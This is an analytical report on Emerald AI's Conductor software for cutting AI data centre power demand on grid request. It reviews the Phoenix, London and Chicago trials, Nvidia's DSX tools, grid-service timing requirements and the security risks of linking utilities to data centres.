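### Greedy and fair policies

The Simulator also needs a policy for dividing the slowdown among jobs, and Emerald AI tested two kinds in Phoenix. A "greedy" policy slows the most flexible jobs as much as it can before slowing any others. A "fair" policy spreads the expected slowdown over all the flexible jobs in proportion to what their tiers allow, so a Flex 3 job would lose about twice as much speed as a Flex 2 job.

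When Conductor uses power caps, spreading the cut across chips usually preserves more computing, because the first watts removed from a chip slow it the least. Suppose that capping a chip at 300 watts instead of 400 reduces its speed by 10%, and capping it at 200 reduces its speed by 35%. To save 200 watts across two chips, Conductor could cap both at 300, for a total loss of 20 percentage points, or cap one at 200 and leave the other at 400, for a loss of 35.

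Pausing is different because a paused job loses all its speed at once. Stopping one large job may be less trouble than interrupting several small ones, and it leaves everyone else's work alone. The Phoenix results follow this pattern:

| Controls and policy | What it did best in Phoenix |
|---|---|
| Power capping, fair | Highest average throughput |
| Pausing, greedy | Fewest jobs affected |
| Power capping and pausing, fair | Best balance between throughput and the number of jobs affected |
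| Pausing and changing the number of GPUs, fair | Highest average throughput without power capping |

None of these is best for every data center. A company running its own models may care most about total output and choose fair power capping. A cloud provider with many customers may prefer to pause the work of one customer who has agreed to it, so that it has only one customer to compensate. If the data center also has a battery, Sivaram would use the most flexible jobs first, then the battery, and then the jobs that are expensive to delay.

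### What the Phoenix job lists allow

Colangelo and colleagues published four lists of jobs that the Phoenix cluster ran, with each job's node count and tier. The jobs in each list filled all 32 nodes, so if every node draws the same power, a 25% power cut is equivalent to switching off eight nodes.

In the first list, live inference labeled Flex 0 took up six nodes. The other 26 had to provide the whole cut, so their power had to fall by 8/26, or about 31%. In the second list, Flex 0 jobs took up 14 nodes, so the power of the other 18 had to fall by 8/18, or about 44%.

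The tiers also limit how far the cut can go. As a rough guide, suppose that a job's speed falls in proportion to its power, and apply the tier limits to the three hours of the event alone. The second list had 14 nodes in Flex 3, which could give up half their power, and four in Flex 2, which could give up a quarter. Together they could provide the equivalent of seven nodes plus one. That is exactly the eight that the utility needs, with nothing to spare. The same calculation for all four lists gives:

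| Job list | Nodes that Conductor may slow | Cut needed from those nodes | Largest cut for the whole cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 80% training, 20% inference | 26 | 31% | 36% |
| 2: 50% training, 50% inference | 18 | 44% | 25% |
| 3: 50% training, 50% inference | 32 | 25% | 35% |
| 4: 90% training, 10% inference | 28 | 29% | 38% |

The second and third lists have the same nominal split between training and inference, but the third could provide a much larger power cut. The main difference is that all the inference in the second list was Flex 0, while none in the third was. An operator who knows only that half the work is inference therefore can't tell how flexible a data center is.

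The period over which Conductor averages the slowdown matters just as much. If it averages over six hours instead of three, and the jobs run at full speed outside the three-hour event, they can lose twice as much throughput during the event. The second list could then, in principle, support a cut of 50%. A Flex 3 job could stop for the entire event, because its average throughput over the six hours would fall by 50%, the limit for its tier.

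A greedy policy might therefore pause the largest job in the second list, a training run on eight nodes that draws 20 kW. This would affect only one of the six jobs, but it would save less than the required 20 kW because the idle chips would still draw power. If they drew 13% of their working power, as the V100 estimate suggests, the pause would save 17.4 kW and Conductor would have to cut another 2.6 kW elsewhere.

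The pause also leaves no time to save the checkpoint, reload it or ramp back up. Even five extra minutes would take the job past its limit. It would be safer to pause the job for part of the event and then slow other jobs while it catches up. Power capping would leave more spare time than calculated here, since the first cuts in power usually reduce speed by a smaller percentage.

### Carrying out the cut

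In Phoenix, Conductor ran as a central program written in Python. It posted new settings to a shared memory store, and a small program on each node watched for changes. When a new power cap appeared, this program applied it to the node's GPUs with Nvidia's standard management tool. When Conductor posted a stop request, the training software saved a checkpoint before the job paused.

Conductor then has to check whether the plan is working. Suppose that at 5 p.m. one job finishes and the scheduler starts another that uses more power, taking the cluster to 62 kW. Conductor has to detect the extra 2 kW and tighten a cap or pause another job. The Phoenix team measured only the GPUs' power. In London, Nebius also supplied meter readings for whole racks, the cabinets that hold the servers, at 20-second and one-minute intervals. Emerald AI combined these with more frequent GPU readings to estimate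 total rack power, including the ordinary processors, storage and network equipment.

Conductor doesn't always get good data from the equipment. In one trial, Sivaram said, readings arrived only every 15 minutes, which would give the software about a dozen in a three-hour event. It then has to rely more on prediction and probably needs a larger margin. Nodes can also stop responding. In the Oregon trial, according to David Roberts, the host of Volts, the software had to count an unreachable node as drawing full power. For a Phoenix node with eight 400-watt GPUs, that rule would mean assuming 3.2 kW instead of the usual 2.5 kW and cutting another 0.7 kW elsewhere.

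The utility cares about the power that the whole site draws from the grid, including power for cooling. Suppose a data center uses 10 MW for computing and 2 MW for cooling and other equipment. If it cuts computing power by 25% and nothing else changes, the total falls from 12 MW to 9.5 MW, or only 21%. Cooling needs do fall as the chips produce less heat, but usually not in proportion. Constantinescu and Atienza put the error from assuming that the site's power falls by the same percentage as computing power at four to seven percentage points, depending on the cooling system. A promise to a utility therefore has to account for cooling and other equipment as well as the chips, and Emerald AI plans to include cooling limits in Conductor's decisions at larger sites.

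When the event ends, Conductor has to restore the load gradually. If every paused job restarted at once while the batteries recharged, the site could briefly draw more power than it did before the cut. To avoid this "snap back", the Arizona utilities required the cluster to ramp up over 15 minutes and stay below its earlier level. In the example, that means adding back about 1.3 kW a minute, which Conductor can do by raising the caps in steps and restarting the jobs one after another. The delayed jobs finish later unless the cluster has spare chips to help them catch up.

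### What Nvidia's DSX software adds

In the early trials, Emerald AI had to connect Conductor to whatever tools each cluster used. Nvidia is now developing standard connections as part of DSX, its collection of designs and software for AI data centers. According to Nvidia, a component called DSX Flex combines a request from the grid with the site's commitments to the utility to produce a power target for the site over a set period. DSX Exchange carries that target to the software controlling the chips, along with readings from cooling systems, batteries and other equipment.

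A program called Dynamic Power Software then divides the available power among the GPUs, adjusting their power limits every few seconds through a management chip on each server. Conductor's Phoenix version needed a program running on the same servers as the customers' jobs, so the newer method should be easier to use where customers rent whole servers and don't want anyone else's software on them.

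Dynamic Power Software can slow a GPU, but it can't decide when or where jobs run, such as by pausing a fine-tuning job until the evening or sending a chatbot's requests to Chicago. It leaves those decisions to Conductor, which has information about the jobs and can choose among them. In March 2026, Emerald AI announced that it had combined its software with two Nvidia products, DSX Flex and DSX Max-Q, in the Oregon trial.

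According to NVIDIA's *Publish Load Target Set*, an outside company's software sends the power target without waiting for a reply, and confirmation comes separately in a report on the site's power. NVIDIA also specifies one message that warns when a site exceeds its target and another that records how the site's control system responded. These reports help a utility follow an event, but metering at the site determines whether the data center complied.

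The system is still unfinished. In August 2026, Nvidia described Dynamic Power Software and DSX Exchange as developer previews, or early versions for customers to test. It also said the power software responds to grid events and emergencies on a "best-effort" basis. A utility that has connected a data center on condition that the center reduce its power use will want a firmer promise, and someone other than Nvidia may have to make it.

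DSX Max-Q is mainly for getting more computing from a fixed supply of power, and has less to do with the grid. SiliconANGLE (2026), reporting on the March 2026 launch, said the software could fit 30% more infrastructure into the same power limit by distributing power as the equipment needs it. GamesBeat's *Nvidia releases Vera Rubin DSX AI factory design with broad support* gives a similar description. Nvidia's documentation now uses MaxQ for a fixed GPU setting that gives the most work per watt, and MaxLPS for the broader system, which Nvidia says can support up to 40% more GPUs.

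This kind of efficiency can reduce the output lost in a power cut. If a site loses 25% of its power but its chips do 10% more work per watt at the lower setting, its output falls by only 17.5%. But an operator who already runs the chips at their most efficient setting all year can't get that gain again. Filling the site with extra GPUs may therefore increase the computing lost with each further cut, even though the site produces more overall.

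DSX Flex could help Emerald AI expand, since a standard interface should make each new data center easier to connect, but it could also help Emerald AI's competitors. NVIDIA names the French energy company ENGIE, Silicon Valley Power and National Grid as users of DSX Flex alongside Emerald AI. If receiving the utility's instructions becomes a routine feature, Emerald AI will have to compete mainly on how well it chooses and manages jobs.

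### The security risk of connecting the two systems

Attackers could exploit software that lets a utility reduce a data center's power. Sivaram acknowledged on Volts that Emerald AI's position between the grid and AI data centers is a "potential security threat". An attacker could send a false instruction to cut power and disrupt valuable computing. A false instruction to restore power during an emergency could be worse, because the grid would lose a reduction it needed. An attacker could also falsify the readings so that the utility believed a site had reduced its power when it hadn't.

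The danger to the grid grows as more data centers use the same system. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia caused about 1,500 MW of data center load to disconnect within seconds. The event was not an attack, but it shows that data centers can change their demand quickly enough to disturb a grid. A swing that large would take about 16 sites the size of the 96 MW one in Manassas. A faulty software update that reached all of them at once could have a similar effect to an attack.

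For DSX Flex, Nvidia requires encrypted connections and a digital signature on each message, so that the receiving software can check who sent an instruction and whether anyone has altered it. These measures should stop an outsider from forging a command or altering one in transit. They would help much less against someone who had broken into the sender's system, because that person could sign false instructions with a genuine key.

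Data centers can limit the damage by refusing unsafe instructions even when the signature is valid. Site controls could, for example, reject a command to restore 50 MW in one second, or keep certain jobs running regardless of the command. Nvidia's power software lets operators set their own power budgets and rules, which could provide some of these limits. Conductor would need to be unable to change those rules, because an intruder who controlled it could pause jobs and change power caps without sending any grid message.

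Sivaram said that a utility might use a circuit breaker to disconnect a data center that failed to reduce its power. A breaker at the grid connection doesn't depend on Conductor, so this last resort would protect the grid even if the software failed or sent false readings. However, the data center could lose its entire supply from the grid, including the power for its Flex 0 jobs.

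## What did the first trial, in Phoenix, show?

Emerald AI ran its first field trial in May 2025 on 256 Nvidia A100 chips at an Oracle cloud data center in Phoenix, Arizona. Two local utilities wanted the cluster to use 25% less power for three hours during their peaks. Conductor achieved this both times, without batteries or new hardware. The trial was the first phase of DCFlex, EPRI's ten-site program for testing flexible data centers.

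The chips would draw about 102 kW at their usual limit of 400 watts each, so the cut can't have been much more than 26 kW. That is far too little to help a city's grid on a hot day. The trial tested whether software could bring the power use of a mix of AI jobs down to a target and hold it there without slowing any job too much.

### Two peaks and a replayed emergency

The utilities, Arizona Public Service (APS) and Salt River Project (SRP), required the cluster to drop to 25% below its average load within 15 minutes and stay there for three hours. It then had another 15 minutes to recover, without rising above its earlier level.

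Conductor used different methods on the two days. For the APS peak on May 1, it paused some jobs and gave others fewer GPUs, but did not cap any chip's power. For the SRP peak at 6 p.m. on May 3, it combined power caps with pauses. Having both options is useful because some cloud companies may not want outside software changing their chips' power limits, and some jobs are hard to interrupt.

The team knew roughly when both peaks would come. Peak events of this kind come with 24 hours' notice, according to Latitude Media's *Nvidia and Oracle tapped this startup to flex a Phoenix data center*. In the May 3 test, the cluster responded to a forecast peak and took 15 minutes to ramp down. NVIDIA's later *Emerald AI Showcases How Grid-Flexible AI Factories Unlock Latent Capacity* describes the test more dramatically, with the cluster responding to "a real power surge" and cutting its consumption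 "immediately".

The team also replayed an emergency from August 2020, when a power plant in California failed during extreme heat and the state's grid operator called on its reserves. Conductor first cut the cluster's power by 15%, then by a further 10%. This is weaker evidence than a surprise instruction would have been, because the team had prepared the event itself. The published graph also averages power over five-minute windows, which could hide a failure to meet the power target for a minute. Such a lapse would hardly matter during a three-hour evening peak, but it could matter in an emergency.

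The team ran 33 experiments of three to six hours each, with 212 jobs in total. Colangelo and colleagues report that Conductor met the power target in every experiment and that no job slowed by more than its flexibility tier allowed.

Most of the 212 jobs must have been repeats, because the four job lists had six to eight jobs each, 26 in all. A perfect record over 33 experiments also doesn't rule out a failure rate that would worry a utility. If Conductor failed one time in 20, it would still have about an 18% chance of passing 33 independent tests in a row.

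### How much speed a power cap costs

The Phoenix team tested power caps on only a few types of job, and found that jobs slowed progressively more as the caps were lowered. In September 2026, Emerald AI published a much larger set of measurements in *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*. Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026) carried out 131 training runs on Nvidia's newer H200 chips, with caps ranging from 200 watts to the chips' full 700 watts. For each job, they divided the percentage of power saved by the percentage of throughput lost, and averaged the result over all the caps that slowed the job. A job that used 20% less power and ran 10% slower would score 2. A score of 1 would mean that speed fell by the same percentage as power.

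All 25 jobs scored above 1, from 1.10 to 2.67. The scores depended partly on whether the model was dense, using all its parameters for every token, or a mixture-of-experts model, using only a fraction of them.

| Type of job | Median score | Approximate throughput lost in a 25% power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model, pre-training or fine-tuning | 1.27 | 20% |
| Mixture of experts, pre-training | 1.43 | 17% |
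| Mixture of experts, fine-tuning | 2.10 | 12% |

The last column divides 25% by the score. It probably overstates the loss a little, because the scores include very low caps, which cause the largest losses. The middle row is also less certain than it looks, because the difference between mixture-of-experts pre-training and the other two types was not statistically significant.

The differences arise because an H200 under a power cap slows its computing circuits but leaves its memory running at almost full speed. A job that spends much of its time waiting for data from memory therefore slows down less than one that keeps the computing circuits busy.

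These scores are only a rough guide to Phoenix, because different generations of chips apply caps differently. But the models in Phoenix were dense, the least flexible type in the table. If such a job lost 20% of its speed for three hours and then ran normally for three more, its average loss would be about 10%, just within Flex 1. So if every job took part, caps alone could cut power use by 25% with fairly mild slowdowns.

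In practice, some jobs won't take part. In the second Phoenix job list, the jobs that Conductor could slow had to cut their power by 44%. At a score of 1.27, that would slow them by about 35% during the event.

The effects of power caps on inference are harder to generalize about. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) describes tests in which a GPU generating text drew only 150 to 215 watts whether its cap was 280 or 700 watts, so the caps saved no power. But when the GPU handled a large batch of requests with long answers, a 280-watt cap cut throughput by up to 44% for some models. An operator with many lightly used chatbots may therefore save little power with caps, and would instead have to switch off some GPUs or send requests elsewhere.

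### How typical were the jobs?

The results depend heavily on which jobs the cluster ran. The team designed the job lists with Databricks, and Colangelo and colleagues say they based the slowdown limits on what customers typically expect.

Depending on the list, 56% to 100% of the GPUs ran jobs that Conductor was allowed to slow, and 44% to 63% ran Flex 3 jobs, which could lose half their throughput. "No breach" means that each job stayed within the limit the team had given it, so a large part of the cluster could have run at half speed. A paying customer might not have agreed to those limits.

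Latitude Media describes the limits as 10%, 25% or 50% longer processing times, which understates the loosest tier. That tier let a job's throughput fall to half its normal level, at which the job takes 100% longer.

Jonathan Frankle, the chief AI scientist at Databricks, told Spieler that often only "a small percentage of jobs are truly non-preemptible", meaning that they can't be interrupted. Data from a working fleet suggest less flexibility. In *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026), Li, at Louisiana State University, analyzed 185 days of public data on 155,410 GPUs belonging to the Chinese company Alibaba. Li estimated that immediately stopping all low-priority work would save 12.1% of the power used by the jobs, or 6.35% of the power used by the data centers as a whole.

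Low-priority jobs accounted for 20.4% of the jobs' power, or 12.1% after subtracting the electricity that idle GPUs would still use. Another 33.1% went to high-priority training and to inference that nobody was waiting for. Li does not count this power as available because stopping the work might mean saving, moving or restarting jobs, but Conductor is designed to slow such work.

Together, the two groups used about 54% of the jobs' power, close to the 56% of GPUs that Conductor could slow in the least flexible Phoenix list. To reduce the jobs' total power by 25%, Alibaba would have to cut the two groups' combined power by about 47%. If the owners of the high-priority jobs refused, a 25% cut would be impossible.

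So the Phoenix lists are plausible, but only if customers accept slowdowns in work they consider important. Li's data comes from only one company and contains no power readings, so Li estimated power from how busy the chips were. Li also points out that controlled tests like the one in Phoenix show that a response is technically possible but don't measure how common flexible work is.

Outside a trial, Conductor also has to manage jobs that nobody has measured beforehand. In the H200 study, Colangelo and colleagues tried to predict a job's score from how heavily it used the chip's memory, which software can measure while the job runs. The predictions were somewhat useful, but they explained only about a quarter of the variation in scores for a type of job the researchers had left out of the data.

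A rough prediction may still be useful. In a simulated 30% power cut, the researchers compared dividing the cut equally with dividing it in the best possible way, which required perfect information about every job. Using the scores to divide the cut recovered 63% of the difference in throughput between the two methods.

### Readings from the chips

Oracle supplied power data for the cluster, according to Spieler. But the method Colangelo and colleagues describe relies on the GPUs' own sensors, which have known weaknesses. According to *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a dataset of GPU power measurements, the sensors on A100 and H100 chips sample power during only part of the time a job is running.

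This probably didn't affect the Phoenix result much. Gaps in sampling should mostly even out over three hours, and a sensor that always read 5% too low would still give the right percentage cut.

The sensors also leave out the rest of the equipment, which is a bigger problem. If the GPUs drew 80 kW and the ordinary processors, fans and network equipment drew a steady 30 kW, a 25% cut in GPU power would reduce the total by only 18%, even before counting the building's cooling. Constantinescu and Atienza note that for frequency response, a service that corrects sudden imbalances on the grid, the measurement that counts is taken at the facility's meter.

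The trial is therefore good evidence that Conductor can cut the power GPUs use by 25%, but weaker evidence that it can do the same for a whole data center.

### What the team left for later trials

Colangelo and colleagues acknowledge that some customers may refuse any slowdown, and suggest moving those customers' work to other data centers. The trial couldn't test whether rewards would persuade customers to choose flexible tiers, because its jobs had no paying customers.

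The researchers consider a single cluster too small to show the effect on a power system, and call for larger trials that collect data from whole data centers and several sites. They also want to test other services that grids pay for, including reductions in power use arranged a day ahead and the constant small adjustments that keep supply and demand in balance.

Anuja Ratnayake, who leads DCFlex at EPRI and co-wrote the paper, told Latitude Media that the team had access only to the computing jobs, not to the data center's cooling or backup power. She wanted at least two later sites to combine all three. A site could then stop drawing power from the grid altogether while its computing continued.

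Ratnayake said some grid planners were still hesitant after seeing the Phoenix results and wanted more field data on whether a data center could go entirely offline. The 25% cut in Phoenix doesn't show whether one could. A planner preparing for the loss of a transmission line may need a customer to disconnect completely, and slowing flexible jobs can't achieve that while live services keep running on grid power.

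### Peer review and the 40% figure

The team released its paper as a preprint in mid-2025. *Nature Energy* published the peer-reviewed version in 2026 as "AI data centres as grid-interactive assets", a title that no longer mentions Phoenix. This version adds a sixteenth author, Brandon Records, whose name was in the preprint's acknowledgments. Records is from Oracle, which ran the data center, and the other authors include people from Emerald AI, Nvidia, SRP and EPRI.

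The main result appears to have stayed the same. In June 2026, Williams and colleagues cited the *Nature Energy* paper for a 25% reduction during peak demand. Nine of them had also co-written that paper, so they knew what it found. Publication in a respected journal makes serious errors in the method less likely, but referees don't normally repeat an experiment. The choice of jobs also still limits how far the result applies elsewhere.

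In a presentation the same month, Emerald AI listed the Phoenix trial with the words "Reduce load by 40%" and gave no source. Neither the preprint nor the company scientists' own summary of the published paper supports that figure. NVIDIA also gives 25% for Phoenix and uses "up to 40%" for London, where Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius reported a cut of that size.

The slide's figure may have come from the London trial. It could also refer to a later test, since DCFlex planned more in Phoenix, beginning with emergencies. A 40% cut might have been possible with some of the original job lists, if power caps reduced speed by a smaller percentage than power. But without measurements from such a test, 25% is the figure to use for Phoenix.

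## Could the software follow a grid operator's surprise orders in London?

In Phoenix, the team knew roughly when each test would come. For a trial in London in December 2025, Emerald AI let National Grid and EPRI choose when to ask for less power and how much less. Over five days, they sent 22 dispatch events to a cluster of 96 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips at a new Nebius data center. The events contained more than 200 power targets, and some required an immediate cut without notice. Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius report that Conductor met every target.

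The cluster drew about 130 kW, roughly as much as 400 British homes, so even a 40% cut saved only 52 kW. The instructions also came from National Grid, which would not normally send them. National Grid owns the high-voltage lines in England and Wales, but the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which was not a partner in the trial, balances supply and demand from minute to minute.

### The cluster and its jobs

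Accounts of the trial differ on how realistic it was. Williams and colleagues, whose paper also covers an experiment in Virginia, write that the cluster operated "under production conditions". According to EPRI's summary of the program, *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)*, the cluster was out of active production during the tests. These descriptions can both be true in a sense, because jobs arrived without warning to Conductor, as they would in a working cloud, but no customer was waiting for the results.

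All the jobs listed in the white paper fine-tuned openly available models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. Dozens ran at once, so the average job can't have used more than about four chips. This made Conductor's task easier, because it could pause one small job at a time. If a single training run had filled the cluster, Conductor could only have slowed or interrupted the whole run.

Williams and colleagues add batch inference to the list, and Emerald AI calls the site an inference cluster in its June 2026 presentation. None of these sources describes a live chatbot with real users. The white paper's claim that critical jobs ran "without latency spikes" therefore means little, since fine-tuning jobs don't have to give users immediate replies.

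The rack readings made the measurements better than in Phoenix. A 30% cut in London therefore covers all the computing equipment, though not the building's cooling. In NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam*, Steve Smith, National Grid's chief strategy officer, says the rack readings took the tests beyond the earlier American ones.

### Football, lightning and four surprises

British grid operators have to prepare for "TV pickup", a surge in demand when millions of viewers put the kettle on during a break in a big match. National Grid and EPRI replayed the demand from England's match against Germany in the Euro 2020 football tournament. According to Emerald AI's presentation, national demand jumped by 1 GW at half-time and 1.6 GW at the end. The cluster used 35% less power for 30 minutes around half-time and 25% less for an hour at the end. (The white paper places the 1 GW surge after a penalty shootout,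 but England won that match 2–0 without one.)

The 35% cut saved about 45 kW, enough to run 15 British kettles. Offsetting the whole half-time surge would take about 2.9 GW of data centers responding in the same way. The surge was also a fairly gentle test of timing, because half-time can be roughly predicted from the football schedule.

The second replay imitated the blackout of August 9, 2019, when lightning struck a transmission line north of London and a wind farm and a gas power plant unexpectedly reduced their output. About 1.1 million customers lost power. National Grid and EPRI sent the cluster the signal without notice, and the cluster reduced its power by about 30% within 40 seconds.

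Probably the most demanding test was a session of nine or 10 hours in which the two organizations sent four orders to cut power. Emerald AI didn't know the timing, size or length of any of them in advance. The first two orders were for cuts of 30% and 40% as fast as possible, and the last two were for cuts of 35% and 30% lasting two to three hours each.

Sources differ on how long the two immediate cuts took. The white paper gives under 30 seconds for the first and under 70 for the second. Williams and colleagues give under 40 seconds and one minute, while Emerald AI's presentation gives under 40 and under 80 seconds. Adshead's *National Grid, Nebius and Emerald hail datacentre power throttling* reports that Sivaram told a conference the cluster had cut its power by over a third within 30 seconds. That is faster than any of the written accounts, unless he meant the time the cluster took to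 pass one-third on its way to 40%.

These differences may come from how each author read the same graph. Nebius's rack meters took a reading every 20 seconds at best, so a 40-second response spans only two or three readings. Any finer timing must depend mainly on the GPUs' sensors and Emerald AI's model of the other equipment.

Other events called for cuts of 10% to 40% lasting two to 10 hours. In the longest, the cluster ran 10% below its normal power for more than 10 hours to imitate a long period with little wind.

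The cluster also followed a signal based on the carbon intensity of British electricity, the amount of carbon dioxide emitted per unit. It adjusted its power every five minutes, using more when the supply was cleaner. EPRI reports that this reduced the associated emissions by more than 10% during the test. Some of that reduction may reflect lower electricity use, since a cluster running steadily at 90% power would also cut its emissions by 10%.

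### What "100% compliance" counted

The partners summarize the results as "100% compliance" with more than 200 power targets and ramp rates. One event could contain many targets. The carbon signal, for example, would produce 12 an hour if each adjustment counted as a target. National Grid's announcement of the results, *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology*, instead refers to more than 200 "grid events". Williams and colleagues also refer to more than 200 grid events in their introduction, but later give the number as 22.

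This affects how much confidence to place in the perfect score. If 200 independent tests all succeeded, one could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 1.5%. With 22 tests, the limit would be about 13%. The London evidence probably falls between the two, because targets a few minutes apart in the same event are related but still give Conductor several chances to fail.

The white paper doesn't give a tolerance for the targets. If the cluster had to drop from 130 kW to 91 kW, a reader can't tell whether 92 kW or 95 kW would have passed. The scoring must have allowed some delay, since two of the events required an immediate cut and the cluster took tens of seconds to make each one. A commercial contract would need to specify the permitted error and delay.

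### What the jobs lost

The only figure for job performance in the white paper comes from the 10-hour test, which had the smallest power cut. The highest-priority jobs kept 98.8% of their normal throughput, so each lost about seven minutes of work. The partners report that the highest-priority jobs kept their performance during the 40% cut, but they don't give a number.

Lower-priority jobs must have accounted for most of the lost throughput. The white paper charts their throughput but doesn't state a number. Emerald AI's later tests on H200 chips allow a rough estimate, since dense models in those tests lost about 8% of their speed when power was cut by 10%. If the London cluster also lost about 8% overall, and half of it ran top-priority jobs that lost 1.2%, the other half would have lost about 15%.

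A 40% cut is much harder on the lower-priority jobs. With half of the cluster protected, the other half would have to cut its power by 80%, so Conductor would have to pause most of the jobs there. Even if the protected jobs took up less of the cluster, at least 40% of the cluster's power would have to go to work that can wait. At Alibaba, low-priority work used only about 20% of the power that went to jobs.

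In its announcement, National Grid extrapolates from the trial to the whole country. It expects more than 6 GW of data centers on the British grid by 2030 and estimates that they could cut their demand by more than 2 GW when needed. That is an average cut of about a third across all of them, including any that mostly run live services or a few large training jobs. The trial shows that one cluster with a favorable mix of jobs can make such a cut, but it doesn't show how many data centers have a similar mix.

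### Whether 40 seconds is fast enough

The white paper calls the cluster's response "comparable to industrial battery storage". For the fastest grid services, this is too generous. A grid's frequency starts to fall as soon as demand exceeds supply, and grid operators pay some suppliers and customers to correct it within seconds. NESO's *Dynamic Services (DC/DM/DR)* and NESO's *Quick Reserve (Phase 2) Guidance Document* (2026) give the British requirements, and Constantinescu and Atienza give the Nordic one:

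| Service | Time allowed for the full response | Would the London cluster meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nordic Fast Frequency Reserve | 0.7 seconds | No |
| Dynamic Containment and Dynamic Moderation, Great Britain | 1 second | No |
| Dynamic Regulation, Great Britain | 10 seconds | No |
| Quick Reserve, Great Britain | 1 minute | Yes for the 30% cut; uncertain for the 40% cut |

The 2019 blackout shows what a slower response might achieve. ESO, the company that balanced the British grid at the time, gives a timeline in its *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019). Within about a second of a lightning strike, the grid had lost 1,481 MW of generation. Automatic reserves, including 472 MW of batteries, stopped the fall in frequency after 25 seconds. Even if the London cluster had received a signal at the moment of the strike, it would have finished cutting its power use too late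 to help stop the fall.

But 58 seconds after the strike, a gas turbine failed, taking away another 210 MW. With no reserves left, the frequency fell again, and 76 seconds after the strike automatic equipment began disconnecting customers. The white paper says the two power plants lost 1.38 GW "within seconds", but according to ESO those losses were spread over about 85 seconds. A response that took 40 seconds could therefore have helped, if the order had come early enough.

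The control room began calling on slower reserves no earlier than 27 seconds after the strike. If data centers had received an order then and taken 40 seconds to respond, they would have finished cutting their power nine seconds before the disconnections began. If they had taken a minute, they would have been 11 seconds too late. To replace the lost turbine's output with 30% cuts, the grid would have needed data centers drawing about 700 MW in total.

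The chips probably aren't the main reason for the delay, since Constantinescu and Atienza's three-chip test system responded well within the Nordic limit. That system looked up power caps that the researchers had calculated in advance, without deciding which jobs to slow. A data center could perhaps make a quick, crude cut in the same way and then let Conductor rearrange the jobs. The London partners don't report testing this.

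Quick Reserve most closely matches what the cluster did, and NESO names TV pickup as one of its uses. But besides responding quickly, a supplier must offer at least 1 MW, about 19 times the largest cut in London, though it can combine several sites in the same region. It must also provide power readings once a second, far more often than the London rack meters did.

NESO also reduces payment if a supplier delivers less than 95% or more than 120% of the agreed amount. For a 30% cut at the London cluster, a shortfall of 2 kW would be enough to reduce the payment. NESO measures the cut against a forecast of the site's power use that the supplier must submit an hour ahead. The constant turnover of jobs would make this forecast difficult for a cluster as small as London's. Power use at a larger site with thousands of jobs would probably be steadier.

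### EPRI's classes of flexibility

A data center can be useful to a grid planner even if it takes longer than a second to respond. EPRI designed the London tests using Flex MOSAIC, its framework for describing how large customers can change their power use. The framework covers when a customer is available, how much notice it needs, and how quickly, how often, for how long and by how much it can change its power use.

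According to EPRI's *DCFlex Flex MOSAIC™ Framework* (2026), utilities often study each flexible project as a special case and make very conservative assumptions about it. Standard classes would give utilities and developers common terms for discussing connections, including the non-firm ones that the London partners want in Britain.

*Grid flexibility classification gives structure to demand response* (Rahkonen, 2026) describes five classes of grid flexibility. Rahkonen works for the Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centers.

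| Class | Notice | Length of each response | Maximum use per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Critical peaking | One day | Up to 5 hours | About 88 hours |
| B: Peaking | One day | Up to 5 hours | 438 hours |
| C: Prolonged | One day | More than 24 hours | 876 hours |
| D: Fast | 5 minutes | Up to 2 hours | 701 hours |
| E: Fully grid responsive | 5 minutes | More than 24 hours | More than 30% of the year |

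Classes C and D also include the requirements of A and B. Even the strictest classes allow five minutes' notice, so the London cluster's response was very fast by this measure. Its cuts lasted long enough for classes A, B and D, but the longest was just over 10 hours, well short of the 24 hours that C and E require.

Meeting those times doesn't settle which class a data center belongs in, because EPRI is still working out how deep a cut each class should require. Rahkonen describes customers going "offline", and Conductor can't take a data center offline by slowing some of its jobs. However, EPRI's online demonstration tool suggests that a data center with 20% computing flexibility could qualify for Class A, and several of the London cuts were larger than that.

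EPRI says the London results helped shape Flex MOSAIC, so the framework isn't an independent standard for judging the cluster. EPRI released it in March 2026, the same month as the white paper. More than 50 organizations have since signed a letter supporting it, including Google, Meta and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid.

The yearly limits are a harder test than anything in London. Class D could require up to 701 hours of cuts a year, almost two hours a day on average, from a data center full of customers' work. Rahkonen expects computing flexibility at such short notice to suit mainly large companies that control their own workloads. A data center landlord doesn't control its tenants' computing, so it would have to write any cuts into their contracts.

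## What did the trials in Chicago, Virginia and Oregon add?

Emerald AI's other three trials tested conditions that the Phoenix and London trials did not. In Chicago, Conductor managed jobs without information about what they were. In the Virginia trial, it moved chatbot-style requests between a data center there and one in Illinois. In Oregon, it kept a cluster's power use reduced for up to 24 hours.

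There is much less public evidence for these trials. EPRI's *Thought Leadership*, the publication list of its flexible data center program, includes papers on Phoenix and London but none on Chicago or Oregon.

### Hidden jobs in Chicago

The Chicago trial used 80 Nvidia H100 chips. In its June 2026 presentation, Emerald AI describes the test as "Shielded / unknown workloads". This seems to mean that Conductor couldn't see what the jobs were or how urgent they were.

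Many data centers are in that position. A company that rents whole servers may not want anyone else to inspect its work, and a landlord may know little more than how much power each tenant uses. Without labels or priorities, Conductor can't distinguish a fine-tuning job that could wait until morning from a chip answering a customer's question. It may also be unable to make the training software save a checkpoint, so pausing a job could destroy hours of work, which leaves power capping as the main option.

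Suppose the 80 chips draw 60 kW and the utility wants a 25% cut. If Conductor is told which half of the chips are doing work that can wait, it can take all 15 kW from those. Without that information, the safest choice is probably to cut every chip's power by a quarter. Going by Emerald AI's later tests on H200 chips, that would slow a typical dense model by about 20%, whether or not someone was waiting for its answers. The software could infer what each chip is doing from its power draw, since training tends to draw steady power while a chatbot's draw varies with its traffic, but a mistake would slow a job that can't wait.

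Emerald AI doesn't appear to have published how Conductor handled this in Chicago, how large the cut was or what happened to the jobs. In March 2026, the company announced that it had completed five demonstrations, but it described only four, leaving out Chicago. The date of the Chicago trial is also uncertain. Emerald AI numbers it second, and S&P Global (2025) reported in October 2025 that the company had taken part in two field trials, one of them in Arizona, and that the London trial was still to come. The Chicago trial had therefore probably finished by then.

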